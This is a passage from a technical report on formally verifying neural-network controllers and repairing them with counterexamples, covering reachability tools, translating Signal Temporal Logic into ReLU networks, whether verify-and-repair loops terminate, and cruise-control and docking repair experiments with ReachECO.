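*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how to learn such functions. The method trains a neural network on samples of the system's behaviour until it appears to meet the conditions, then uses an SMT solver to check them on the full model, and alternates between the two steps. This resembles the loop that Qin and colleagues proposed in 2020, but it retrains the network that serves as the proof instead of the policy. Some of the methods Abate surveys train a controller and its proof together.

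A failed certificate check is harder to interpret than a failed check of an unrolled run. The solver may have found a state where the policy is about to break its rule, or only a state where the certificate fits badly. Engineers have to simulate from that state to find out which, and even then the policy may never reach that state in practice. Once a certificate exists, current tools can check it quickly, as they did with the safety certificates in the 2026 neural-network verification competition.

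### Pushing sets through the network

Reachability analysis follows a set of states at once. It starts with all permitted start states, computes a set that contains every state the car could be in after one step, and repeats this for each further step. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, the rule holds up to the last step. The sets usually include some states the car can't reach, because exact sets take too much computation. These extra states can cause false alarms, but they can't make the analysis miss a violation.

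Suppose the adversary starts 30 metres from the line at a speed between 17 and 19 m/s. It brakes below 18 m/s and accelerates at 18 m/s or above, which is the right decision in each case. After one second, the cars fall into two groups:

| | Speed | Distance to line |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that braked | 11 to 12 m/s | 15 to 16 m |
| Cars that accelerated | 21 to 22 m/s | 9.5 to 10.5 m |
| Smallest box around both | 11 to 22 m/s | 9.5 to 16 m |

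A tool that keeps only the box must include the possibility of a car travelling at 18 m/s, 12 metres from the line. That state is in the losing set, so the tool reports a possible violation, although no car in either group is near that state. Splitting the start speeds at 18 m/s and following each half separately removes the false alarm.

Policies that choose among a few fixed actions are especially prone to this problem, because neighbouring states can lead to very different next states. Besides splitting, tools can use shapes that fit better than boxes, or calculate several steps together, which loses less information between them. Calculating steps together brings back some of the computation that unrolling requires.

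A false alarm gives the trainer nothing to learn from, so CORA, a reachability tool, first simulates random runs to look for a real violation. If it finds one, it confirms that run with a set-based calculation. Otherwise, it tries to prove that the rule holds.

### Turning the formula into a network

The methods described so far suit rules of the form "never enter this state". A Signal Temporal Logic formula can also require a response within a certain time, or that one condition hold until another is met. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) handle such rules by turning the formula itself into a ReLU network. Deshmukh co-wrote both this paper and the 2020 proposal.

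The translation works because robustness consists only of minimums and maximums, and four ReLU units can compute either:

`min(x, y) = ½ · [ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)]`

The first two terms together give x + y, and the last two subtract the absolute difference between x and y. Half of the result is the smaller number. For the maximum, the last two terms have plus signs.

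Here is the rule "always below 30 m/s" over two steps of one second. The controller's acceleration is 3 − ReLU(v − 28), so it starts to ease off at 28 m/s. The unrolled system and the two margins are:

`v1 = v0 + 3 − ReLU(v0 − 28)`
`v2 = v1 + 3 − ReLU(v1 − 28)`
`x = 30 − v1`
`y = 30 − v2`

The formula's network takes x and y and returns their minimum, which is the robustness of the run:

| Start speed v0 | v1 | v2 | x | y | Output |
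|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 27 | 30 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 28 | 31 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 26 | 29 | 31 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

For a start speed of 25 m/s, the four units return 1, 0, 3 and 0, so the robustness is (1 − 0 − 3 − 0)/2 = −1. The whole calculation from start speed to robustness is now one ReLU network with one input and one output. Checking the rule for all start speeds from 24 to 26 m/s therefore means checking whether this output is always positive. It isn't, since it falls to −1 at 25 m/s.

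If the controller eases off at 26 m/s instead of 28, v1 lies between 27 and 29 m/s and v2 is always 29. The output is then 1 for every start speed in the range, so the car obeys with 1 m/s to spare. But a tool that tracks only ranges couldn't prove this. It would compute that x + y is between 2 and 4 and x − y is between 0 and 2, then combine the smallest sum with the largest difference, although no single run has both. Its lower bound would be ½ · (2 − 2) = 0. Tighter bounds or splitting the range of start speeds would make the proof possible.

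For longer runs, Hashemi and colleagues arrange the minimums like a knockout tournament. Twenty time points need 19 minimums, or 76 ReLU units, in five rounds, and the depth of the formula's network grows with the logarithm of the run's length. The unrolled system that feeds this network needs one copy of the controller per step. Each copy also passes on all the earlier states, because the formula may refer to them. The formula's 76 units add little to the 6,000 in 20 copies of a 300-unit controller.

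The translation is more useful for rules that combine several conditions than for a plain speed limit, where an engineer could just as well bound each speed separately. Hashemi and colleagues rewrite a formula so that "not" applies only to single inequalities. The red-light rule then becomes "at every moment, the light isn't red, or the car is before the line, or it is past the far edge". If p is the signed distance to the line, the rule's robustness is the smallest value of max(p, −10 − p) while the light is red. The car that holds its speed and then accelerates is at p = −7.5 when the light changes, which gives a robustness of −2.5, the same shortfall as in the first table.

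The exact translation requires a model of the car's motion that is either a ReLU network or a set of linear equations. The model can be learned from data, which could help with a simulator such as CARLA, whose equations may be hard to extract. An engineer could train a ReLU network to imitate the simulated car and verify the adversary against that network. The proof would then need to allow for the network's errors.

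Qin and colleagues' adversaries don't fit the translation directly because they choose one of three accelerations. A tiny change in speed can switch their output from 0 to 3 m/s², but a ReLU network's output never jumps. An engineer would have to add the comparisons between the action scores as separate conditions, as in a one-step query, or train an adversary that outputs its acceleration as a number.

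For controllers with other activation functions, Hashemi and colleagues calculate how fast the robustness can change as the start state changes. If it changes by at most 4 per metre and one simulated run has a robustness of 1, every start less than 0.25 metres away must also satisfy the rule. If such samples cover the whole start set, they prove that every start in it satisfies the rule. But the number of samples needed grows rapidly with the number of state variables. Their experiments use linear and neural models of the controlled system.

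*SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic* is closer to the literal wording of the 2020 plan. For systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches, it translates bounded checks of general STL formulas into logical formulas for a solver. Neither method changes a policy that fails. *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Feedback Controllers for Temporal Logic Tasks* (Fainekos, 2024), a set of slides by another of Hashemi's co-authors, lists repairing a network after failed verification among the challenging research problems.

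### What the tools can handle

An annual comparison of reachability tools shows how far these methods get with a neural network in control. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, ran four tools on 12 benchmarks. The controllers have fewer than 1,000 neurons, and the tools follow the systems in continuous time, so nothing can slip through between two steps. These results are the most relevant to a test adversary:

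| Task | State variables | Control steps | Tools that proved it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 50 | 4 | 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 30 | 2 | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Same robot, training on sets of states | 4 | 30 | 4 | 2 to 33 seconds |
| Quadrotor reaching and holding an altitude | 12 | 50 | 2 | 33 seconds to 58 minutes |
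| Spacecraft docking under a speed limit | 4 | 40 | 0 | – |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 500 | 0 | – |

The cruise-control benchmark resembles Qin and colleagues' lead-car case, except that the tools verify the following car, which must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts to brake. The proof covers a range of starting speeds only 0.2 m/s wide for each car, and a single braking command for the lead car. Covering all pairs of speeds from 0 to 30 m/s in pieces of that size would take 22,500 such proofs. At half a second each, the time JuliaReach took, they would take about three hours. That is acceptable for a final certificate but slow for a check after every round of retraining.

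The docking benchmark is small but hard to verify. Its controller, trained by reinforcement learning, must obey a speed limit that rises with distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear rule. The controller seems to obey the limit in simulation, but CORA's sets grew too large to be useful, and JuliaReach succeeded only after the range of start velocities was halved. The pole-balancing task is hard because it has many short control steps, and CORA verified it only for a start set 40 per cent as wide as the original in each dimension.

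How the designer trains the controller can matter as much as the choice of tool. CORA took 412 seconds for the robot with standard training but 2.3 seconds for the one trained on sets of states. The designer of an adversary could use the same kind of training to make later proofs faster.

These tools still have difficulty with networks that choose among fixed actions. One benchmark is an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which nine small networks each choose among nine pieces of advice. CORA and JuliaReach needed special code to handle it. The pilot can follow the advice with different accelerations, but all three tools that attempted the benchmark fixed one way of choosing the acceleration instead of covering every possibility. For a test adversary, the vehicle under test takes the pilot's role, so a proof that assumes one fixed way of reacting would not be enough.

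Working backwards can save time. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, compute forward sets for most of the run and backward sets for the last few steps. A backward set contains every state from which the system may reach a forbidden state within those steps. If the last forward set doesn't touch it, and no earlier forward set contains a forbidden state, the rule holds. They compared this with forward analysis alone, using three sizes of network for each system:

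| System | State variables | Steps | Forward only | Forward and backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 2 to 3 seconds | 6 to 9 seconds |
| Simple car | 4 | 50 | 19 to 49 minutes | 4 to 7 minutes |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 10 | 97 to 120 minutes | 58 to 70 minutes |

The forward analysis of the aircraft took only 3 per cent longer with the largest networks than with the smallest, though the largest had four times as many neurons. For small controllers, analysing the vehicle's motion seems to take longer than analysing the network. Akinwande and colleagues encode both as optimisation problems, which is precise but makes the analysis slow. The tools in the ARCH comparison took 7 to 11 seconds on their own version of the simple car.

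A backward set depends on the policy, whereas the losing set contains only states from which every policy fails. If the adversary in the yellow-light case holds its speed at the start, its start state is in the backward set but not in the losing set, so retraining could still produce a policy that obeys the rule from there. One second later, the car is in both sets, and no policy can obey the rule from there.

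## How can a failed check feed back into training, and does the loop end?

A failed check usually produces a counterexample, which Qin and colleagues planned to use for retraining. Written out, such a loop might look like this:

```
1  train the policy π and start an empty list C
2  verify π: search for a counterexample x
3  if none exists, stop: π obeys the rule
4  replay x; if it is a false alarm, refine the check and go to 2
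5  add x to C, repair π on all of C, and go to 2
```

Repairing a trained policy means training it further or editing its network so that it satisfies a rule it violated.

Replaying means running the actual policy from the reported state. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a solver that does this itself, evaluating the network exactly on each candidate and reporting only real violations. If the replay shows no violation, the engineer can split the set of states that caused the false alarm or tighten the solver's tolerance.

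Without the replay, a false alarm can stall the loop, as *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (2018) warns. If dReal reports a violation for a car that stays just below its limit, the trainer finds nothing to correct and returns the same policy, and dReal may report the same state again. Training the policy to a slightly stricter limit, with a margin larger than the solver's tolerance, prevents this.

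### Repairing the lead car

The lead-car network from the one-step check had two faults. It accelerated when already close to its 30 m/s limit, and it braked to a standstill in front of a close follower. Its scores were h1 for braking, 2 for holding speed and 10 − 4·h2 for accelerating, where h1 = ReLU(30 − d) and h2 = ReLU(v − 28).

The solver's example of speeding was a car at 29.8 m/s with the follower 50 metres behind. Accelerating scored 2.8 in that state and holding speed scored 2, so the car accelerated. If the trainer changes the score for accelerating to 10 − 5·h2, that score drops to 1 and the car holds its speed. The car then chooses to accelerate only at speeds up to 29.6 m/s, so it never exceeds 29.9 m/s.

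This leaves the braking fault. At 0.3 m/s with the follower 10 metres behind, braking still scores 20 and accelerating 10. Suppose the trainer adds a third unit that is active only below 1 m/s and lowers the score for braking:

`h3 = ReLU(1 − v)`

`brake = h1 − 40·h3`
`hold = 2`
`accelerate = 10 − 5·h2`

Braking now scores 20 − 28 = −8 in that state, and the car accelerates. Neither query has a solution any more:

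- To exceed the upper limit, the car must accelerate at a speed above 29.7 m/s. Then h2 is above 1.7 and accelerating scores less than 1.5, but holding speed scores 2.
- To fall below the lower limit, the car must brake at a speed below 0.4 m/s. Then h3 is above 0.6, so braking scores less than 30 − 24 = 6, but accelerating scores 10.

The speed range from 0.1 to 30 m/s is therefore an invariant, and the car obeys the rule for the whole run. At 1 m/s or more, h3 is zero, so the car can still brake in front of a close follower.

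These two repairs don't interfere with each other because h2 is active only above 28 m/s and h3 only below 1 m/s, but other repairs might interfere. For example, the trainer could have removed the braking fault by raising the constant in the score for accelerating from 10 to 31, since h1 never exceeds 30. But at 29.8 m/s accelerating would then score 31 − 9 = 22, and the car would speed again. The loop therefore keeps its old counterexamples in C. Running the new network on them takes almost no time and would reveal the speeding before the solver starts.

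### Ways to use a counterexample

The simplest method is to label the counterexample with a permitted action and fine-tune the network on it. For the lead car, a sensible label is the permitted action with the highest score, which is holding speed in the speeding example and accelerating in the braking example. Labels are harder to find if nobody knows the right action, as in a merge. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) points out that getting them may require collecting new data.

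Fine-tuning on a single state may correct that state and little else, so the training loop in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) samples more points near each counterexample. Fine-tuning may also make the network worse in states it used to handle well. To guard against this, one baseline in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) draws half of every training batch from 100,000 safe decisions collected from the original controller. For a test adversary, the most important decisions to keep would be those that led to failures without breaking the adversary's rules.

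Agents trained by Q-learning have an additional problem because their scores estimate future reward. Fine-tuning can push the score for accelerating below the score for holding speed, but further Q-learning may push it back up if the reward hasn't changed.

The engineer can also start more training episodes near the violation, so that the agent finds the right action itself instead of being given it. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with violations that occur during training. The method takes the state one step before the violation and widens each measurement into a short interval, which gives a "bubble" of similar states. It merges bubbles that nearly coincide, so that one frequent violation doesn't crowd out the others. Each new episode starts in a randomly chosen bubble with probability ε, and anywhere in the state space otherwise.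 This probability falls during training, which keeps the agent from getting stuck with a poor choice of starting states.

A solver's counterexamples could also supply the bubbles. In one of Marzari and colleagues' examples, each interval covers 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which for the lead car would be about 5 metres of gap and 1.5 m/s of speed. The engineer would have to cut the bubble off at 30 m/s, because a car that starts above that limit has already broken the rule.

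This should help most with rare faults. One variant of the network broke the limit in only about one state in 16,600. A bubble around such a state would raise the share of violating states to about one in 420.

Starting training episodes from bubbles requires a simulator that can start in any state and a reward that penalises the violation. Marzari and colleagues prove that their mixture of starting states preserves, in the worst case, an existing guarantee that the reward improves steadily during training. Violations may still remain, so the solver has to check the retrained agent.

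In *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, Boetius and Leue (2024) train a second network, called a safety critic, to predict the lowest robustness in the rest of the run. They then change the policy until the critic predicts at least zero for every counterexample. Requiring the runs themselves to be safe would be more direct, but the trainer would have to simulate them again after each small change to the policy. The gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight, could also explode because a run applies the policy many times in a row.

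However, the critic can wrongly rate a counterexample as safe, and training then doesn't push the policy to change there. Boetius and Leue therefore correct the critic on the known counterexamples before each change to the policy. Even then, training can loop. After the policy changes, the critic learns the new policy's mistakes and may forget the old ones, so the policy can return to its original weights. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data to prevent this.

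Another option is to solve for the new weights directly, using the rule at each counterexample as a constraint. This is easy if only the last layer may change, because the scores are linear in its weights. In the speeding example, h2 is 1.8, so if the score for accelerating is 10 − w·h2, any w above about 4.44 brings it below 2. But with w = 4.45, the car still accelerates at 29.75 m/s, because the constraint applies only at the counterexample.

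Some methods can guarantee a repair for a whole region in which the network is linear. According to *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, these methods work only if the network is built from linear pieces, as ReLU networks are, and the rule explicitly constrains the network's output. "Don't accelerate above 29.7 m/s" is such a rule, but "don't be in the intersection on red" isn't.

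A local patch leaves the original network unchanged and adds a correction that is zero outside a chosen region, just as h3 is zero above 1 m/s. REASSURE builds such patches for ReLU networks, but it requires the faulty region and the correct output inside it as inputs. A patched network can also be harder to verify. Kresse and colleagues couldn't certify a network they had patched with REASSURE because their verifier doesn't support the patched architecture.

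All these methods work better on a policy that is already nearly right. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports that without a good starting point, counterexamples accumulated until training failed. It therefore uses them only for a final, slight correction. An adversary should likewise learn most of its obedience from the reward before the solver looks for the remaining faults.

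### When the mistake came earlier

Correcting the decision at a counterexample helps only if a permitted action still exists there. In the yellow-light example, once the car has held its speed for the first second, it is in the losing set, where every choice ends in a violation. No label for this state is correct, so patching the decision there can't help.

Training episodes that start there can teach the agent only that the state is bad. Q-learning can pass this information back to the decision one second earlier, but only if the agent also trains on runs that include that decision. A safety critic suits such cases better because it rates the whole remaining run.

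Kresse and colleagues' repair method, ReachECO, searches backwards for the decision that caused the violation. It works on policies that divide the states into cells and assign one action to each cell. ReachECO follows sets of states forward until one of them may break the rule, then tries other actions at the last step before the violation. If none helps, it goes back another step and looks for an action after which the car can stay safe for two steps, and so on. In the yellow-light example, it would find no safe action with one second left, then go back to the start and find that either braking or accelerating would keep the car safe.

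To save computation, ReachECO merges sets that fall into the same cell. Merging can cause false alarms, so ReachECO repeats the relevant step without merging before it goes back. It also records states from which every action fails. These states are part of the losing set, and recording them means later searches can stop sooner.

Two violations may call for different actions in the same cell. ReachECO keeps all the solutions it has found for each violation, and a constraint solver searches for one action per cell that resolves every violation while staying close to the original policy. If no such combination exists, ReachECO goes further back in time for some of the violations.

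### Does the loop end?

Each repair may create a new counterexample, so the loop could in principle run forever. Boetius and colleagues (2023) study this question by treating repair as an optimisation problem:

`minimise J(θ) subject to g(θ, x) ≥ 0 for all x in X`

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and J measures how badly the network does its job. For an adversary, J could be the share of runs in which the vehicle under test doesn't fail. g(θ, x) measures how well the network's output satisfies the rule in state x, and is negative if the output breaks the rule. Since X contains infinitely many states, the problem has infinitely many constraints.

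The loop starts without constraints and adds one for each counterexample. If it ends, it has solved the full problem, because the final weights are the best ones under the constraints on the list and also satisfy all the others. (If each repair finds only a local optimum, the result is also only a local optimum.)

The lead car shows how the loop can fail to end. Suppose the trainer may change only the weight w in the score 10 − w·h2 and always makes the smallest change that fixes the known counterexamples. Suppose also that the solver returns any speeding state it finds:

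| Round | Speed in the counterexample | w must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.8 | 4.44 |
| 2 | 29.75 | 4.57 |
| 3 | 29.725 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 29.7125 | 4.67 |

Any w above 4.71 would remove the fault. But if each new counterexample lies half as far from 29.7 m/s as the previous one, w approaches 4.71 without reaching it. Boetius and colleagues prove with a similar example that the loop may not end, even for a linear model, if the verifier returns arbitrary counterexamples. In their example, the weight has to reach 1, but the counterexamples only push it towards 0.5.

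The loop does end here if the solver always returns the worst counterexample, the state in which the score for accelerating exceeds the score for holding speed by the most. Between 29.7 and 30 m/s this difference is linear in the speed, so it is largest at one end of the range, which is 29.7 m/s when w = 4. Fixing that state requires a w of about 4.71, which also fixes every other speed in the range.

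But "worst" has to refer to the scores. If the solver instead searched for the car furthest over the limit, it would return the highest speed at which the car still accelerates. The smallest repair would then lower this speed only slightly, and the loop would again make slow progress.

Boetius and colleagues' proof for linear models uses the same idea. The worst counterexample is always at a corner of the set of inputs, and a set bounded by finitely many flat sides has finitely many corners. Their results are as follows:

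| Model | Counterexamples | Does the loop end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Worst | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | Worst | Yes |
| Neural network, bounded inputs | Worst | Open |
| Neural network, unbounded inputs | Worst | Not always |
| Any of these | Arbitrary | Not always |

The results showing that the loop ends assume linear rules. The result for single neurons also assumes that each input has its own fixed range and that the verifier returns counterexamples at the corners of the input region when it can.

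Boetius and colleagues show that the loop may never end when inputs are unbounded. Their example is a small ReLU network in which only one weight, θ, may change. Any θ up to 1 satisfies the rule for every input. A large θ performs better but satisfies the rule only for inputs up to θ − 3. Since a large enough θ satisfies any finite list of constraints, the loop keeps raising θ and never returns a value up to 1, and each new counterexample lies further out.

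The lead car falls under the open case because its inputs are bounded: its speed has limits, and the program can cap the reported gap at 100 metres. The argument about corners doesn't apply to a network with several layers, because the worst counterexample can lie anywhere in the input range and can move after each repair. The question still seems to be open, since in November 2026 Kresse and colleagues cited the 2023 paper for the statement that fine-tuning on counterexamples may never end.

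Engineers can guarantee that the loop ends by requiring a margin. Suppose every repair must put the score for holding speed at least 0.1 above the score for accelerating. Each round then raises w by at least 0.05, and w never has to exceed 4.77. Starting from 4, the loop ends within 15 rounds, whichever counterexamples the solver returns. *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* proves a general version of this result for certificates with bounded parameters. With a fixed margin, each counterexample rules out the current candidate and all others within a certain distance of it, and only finitely many such neighbourhoods fit in the parameter range.

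The same argument applies to a ReLU network with bounded weights and inputs, because a small change in the weights then changes the scores only slightly. But the number of neighbourhoods grows exponentially with the number of weights, so the limit on rounds is far too high to be useful. The argument also assumes that every repair succeeds, but gradient-based training may fail to find suitable weights even if they exist. In practice, the loop needs a time limit. For example, *Fossil 2.0* (2023) presents a tool that retrains certificates on counterexamples until it has a proof or runs out of time.

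### Policies with finitely many versions

A policy stored as a table avoids the problem. The Q-table described earlier has speed bands of 0.5 m/s and 100 bands for the gap. Each counterexample to the speed rule identifies one wrong action in one cell, which the trainer can ban there permanently. Only accelerating in the top speed band and braking in the bottom one can break the rule within a step, so the loop ends after at most 200 bans. If the check lists all faulty cells at once, one round is enough. Lowering the action's Q-value instead of banning it is not enough, because later training may raise the value again.

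Kresse and colleagues extend this guarantee to rules that cover many steps. They use quantised networks, which round their inputs and outputs to a limited number of values. Such a network can be trained like any other, but it is equivalent to a finite table, so only finitely many policies exist. Each failure adds a constraint that rules out the current policy. They prove that ReachECO therefore ends, either with a policy that passes the check or with the answer "unknown".

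If ReachECO tries every action at every step, it finds a policy of this kind that passes its check whenever one exists. Kresse and colleagues call this exhaustive search "largely aspirational", since the number of possible actions can be large. With a more limited search, a result of "unknown" may mean only that ReachECO didn't try the right action. Even after an exhaustive search, a safe policy may exist that the check can't certify, because the check works with sets that are larger than necessary.

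An ordinary network stored on a computer also has a finite number of possible versions, but the number is too large for this to help in practice. With 1,000 weights of 32 bits each, a network has 2^32,000 possible versions.

Rounding the weights also affects how hard it is to decide whether any repair exists. For real-valued weights, Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, places this question in a complexity class beyond the one that contains ordinary verification of ReLU networks. Verification multiplies unknown values by fixed weights, but in repair the weights are unknown too, so the formula contains products of unknowns. Wurm notes that restricting the weights to a finite grid puts the question in a different class.

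In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) run the loop on a much simpler program that imitates the network, and do not repair the network itself. Their program for balancing a pendulum has only two weights. A program that imitated an adversarial network would be easier to verify, but it might be too simple to reproduce the network's attacks.

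### Which counterexamples work best in practice

Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find, and Boetius and colleagues showed that the loop may not end in that case. To test whether this matters, they compared a verifier modified to search for the worst counterexample with a version that stops at the first. They used 34 repair tasks for the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, 50 for a network that reads handwritten digits, and 150 for smaller networks.

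For the aircraft and digit networks, repair was usually faster when the verifier stopped early than when it searched for the worst counterexample. Searching for the worst counterexample often saved repair rounds, but each search took much longer. For the smaller networks, the two approaches rarely differed by more than 30 seconds. Some repairs failed, but the experiments showed no practical disadvantage to stopping early.

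One likely reason is that gradient-based training rarely stops at the smallest sufficient change, so it also corrects nearby states and avoids the creeping in the lead-car example. Solvers that compute exact candidates lack this advantage. In *Counterexample Guided Synthesis of Switched Controllers for Reach-While-Stay Properties* (2015), SMT solvers produced both the candidates and the counterexamples. These were often nearly identical from one round to the next, and the loop failed on most benchmarks. It became practical once the solver searched only for violations of at least a minimum size. When the solver found none, the loop reduced that minimum step by step to zero, so the final check still covered every violation.

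Falsifiers can save even more time. In Boetius and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, a falsifier that follows the network's gradients was about ten times as fast as the verifier that stopped early, and it sometimes found larger violations. The researchers used it until it found nothing more, then switched to the verifier for the proof. One run of the verifier was often not enough, because it found further counterexamples and several more repairs were necessary.

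In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) search during training for states that violate the required conditions as badly as possible and add them to the training data. They use an SMT solver to certify the result.

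## How well have verify-and-repair loops worked?

Nobody seems to have published results from running the full loop on an adversarial test agent. The published loops repair controllers that are meant to be safe, such as those for cruise control, spacecraft docking and ships that have to give way. Their results still show whether counterexamples can turn a policy that breaks a rule into one that provably keeps it, how long this takes, and how much of the original behaviour remains.

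The experiment closest to Qin and colleagues' lead-car case is Kresse and colleagues' repair of an adaptive cruise control, from November 2026. They used ReachECO, their method of searching backwards from a violation for the mistake that caused it.

### Repairing a cruise control

The controlled car follows a lead car that drives at constant speed, and must never hit it. The state is the gap between the cars and the closing speed. Ten times a second, the controller picks an acceleration of up to 100 m/s² in either direction, about ten times as hard as an ordinary car can brake. Even at full braking, a car closing in at speed v needs a gap of more than v²/200 to avoid a crash. If the gap is smaller, the car is in the losing set.

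Suppose the gap is 5 metres, the closing speed is 30 m/s, and the controller does nothing:

| Situation | Gap | Closing speed | Gap needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 m | 30 m/s | 4.5 m |
| After doing nothing for 0.1 s | 2 m | 30 m/s | 4.5 m |
| After full braking for 0.1 s | 2.5 m | 20 m/s | 2 m |

If ReachECO is given only the rule that the gap must stay above zero, it accepts doing nothing at the first decision. At the second decision, every action leads to a crash, since even full braking would leave a gap of −0.5 metres. ReachECO then goes back to the first decision and searches for an action after which the car can stay safe for two steps, such as full braking. If ReachECO is given the losing set, it rejects doing nothing straight away because that leads into the set, so it doesn't have to go back.

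The repair then has to change this decision without changing the others. Kresse and colleagues' quantised networks, called Differentiable Weightless Controllers, are built from small lookup tables. In the cruise control, each cell with a single action covers 2.5 metres of gap and 5 m/s of closing speed. The patch is a small circuit that detects when the state is in a repaired cell and adds a stored correction to the controller's output. In all other cells it adds zero, so the output stays the same. ReachECO then repeats the check from the earliest time step that the patch could have affected.

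Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers by reinforcement learning, with a large penalty for crashes. Each still crashed in 12 to 33 per cent of 1,000 test runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved that they never crash, however long the run. The proof covers about 96 per cent of the states in which the car is closing in from less than 100 metres and can still avoid a crash. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, presumably because the controllers no longer incurred the crash penalty.

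How long the repair takes depends heavily on what ReachECO knows about the losing set. These are average times for gaps of up to 30 metres:

| Information about the losing set | Time |
|---|---|
| None, and ReachECO doesn't record losing states it finds | 163 s |
| None at first, but ReachECO records losing states | 29 s |
| Part of the set, computed in advance | 11 s |
| The exact set | 3 s |

In these runs, ReachECO could choose among 11 accelerations. For gaps of up to 100 metres, searching through them was infeasible without the exact set, because ReachECO had to look at least 11 steps ahead, and 11 choices at each of 11 steps give about 285 billion sequences. Kresse and colleagues therefore allowed only full braking as a replacement action, and the repair took 19 seconds. But this restriction relies on knowledge of the task, since full braking is always the safest response to a car ahead.

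The unrealistic brakes also keep the search short. From a closing speed of 30 m/s, the car needs three steps to match the lead car's speed. At 6 m/s², the braking used in the yellow-light example, it would need 50 steps, so the decisive mistake could come much earlier. Kresse and colleagues list such deep searches as a limitation of their method.

### Patching compared with retraining

Kresse and colleagues also built several loops from existing tools. Two of them follow the pattern of the 2020 proposal, in which a verifier finds failing states and a trainer fine-tunes the network on them until the check succeeds. One uses BBReach, which follows sets of states through policies divided into cells. The other uses NCubeV, which checks a ReLU network against a range of safe actions already proved correct. In both, the trainer labels the failing states with full braking and mixes in safe decisions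 from the original controller.

The results for gaps of up to 100 metres are as follows:

| Method | Losing set known? | Time | States changed | Average change | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | 2 s | 8% | 0.036 | Yes |
| BBReach and fine-tuning | Yes | 25 s | 97% | 0.324 | Yes |
| NCubeV and fine-tuning | Yes | 1,760 s | 48% | 0.036 | Yes |
| NCubeV and REASSURE patches | Yes | 88 s | 1% | 0.003 | Not possible |
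| ReachECO, full braking only | No | 19 s | 13% | 0.057 | Yes |
| STLGym fine-tuning | No | 47 s | 41% | 0.151 | No |

The times for REASSURE and STLGym cover only the repair. "States changed" is the share of states in which the controller's output moved by more than 0.000001, on a scale where full braking is 1. Adjusting a network's weights moves most of its outputs slightly, so this low threshold makes fine-tuning look more disruptive than it is. The NCubeV loop changed six times as many states as ReachECO did, but the average size of the change was the same. The BBReach loop, however, changed the controller's output by almost a third of full braking on average.

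The BBReach loop is also the fairest comparison, because it started from the same type of controller as ReachECO and used the same verifier implementation. ReachECO was about 12 times as fast and changed the output about a ninth as much. The NCubeV loop used a different kind of network and a different verifier, so its time is weaker evidence about fine-tuning, and that time varied widely between runs. Another limitation is that Kresse and colleagues set up these rival loops themselves.

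The more important result for the 2020 proposal is that both fine-tuning loops ended with a proof, although no theorem guarantees that such loops end. But both needed the losing set, the states where a crash is unavoidable, because those states have no correct action to train on.

REASSURE, which adds local patches to a ReLU network, changed the fewest states. It started from one of the safer networks, with crashes in 13 per cent of test runs. The patched network has not been proved safe.

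STLGym has no verifier in its loop. It derives a reward from a Signal Temporal Logic formula, much as Qin and colleagues do for their adversaries. Kresse and colleagues used it to fine-tune a controller five times, for 200,000 steps each, with a reward at each step proportional to the smallest gap so far in the run. They started a tenth of the training episodes close to the edge of the losing set. They tested each of the five controllers at ten points during training, and in all 50 tests some runs that started near the edge ended in a crash, so there was no crash-free controller to verify. This is only one task, but it is direct evidence that rewarding a rule's robustness may not produce a policy that always obeys the rule.

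### When test runs and proofs disagree

In Car2D, another of Kresse and colleagues' tasks, a car steers past two obstacles. The original controller had no violations in 1,000 sampled runs, but reachability analysis found a possible one after three time steps. ReachECO changed the steering in 39 of the policy's 40,000 cells, and after 42 seconds the controller passed the check. The sampled runs had almost never entered several of the repaired regions.

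Kresse and colleagues offer two explanations. The sampling may have missed a rare violation, or the analysis may have included states that the car can't reach. The 1,000 clean runs don't rule out the first, because a controller that fails in 0.3 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 1,000 without a failure. If the second is right, the patch only made an already safe controller easier to certify. In an adversary, such a patch would forbid lawful behaviour. This would hardly matter with 39 cells, but a cruder analysis could forbid much more.

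The third task is docking a spacecraft under a speed limit that rises with distance. No entrant in the 2025 competition for reachability tools could solve this problem for the full set of starting states. ReachECO certified three controllers for it, in 15 to 65 minutes each, and followed the sets of states for more than 850 steps. It succeeded largely because the controllers assign a single action to each cell, so the analysis doesn't need to approximate a neural network.

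The three docking controllers needed very different repairs:

- One had been safe in every test run, but ReachECO had to change five cells before it could certify the controller.
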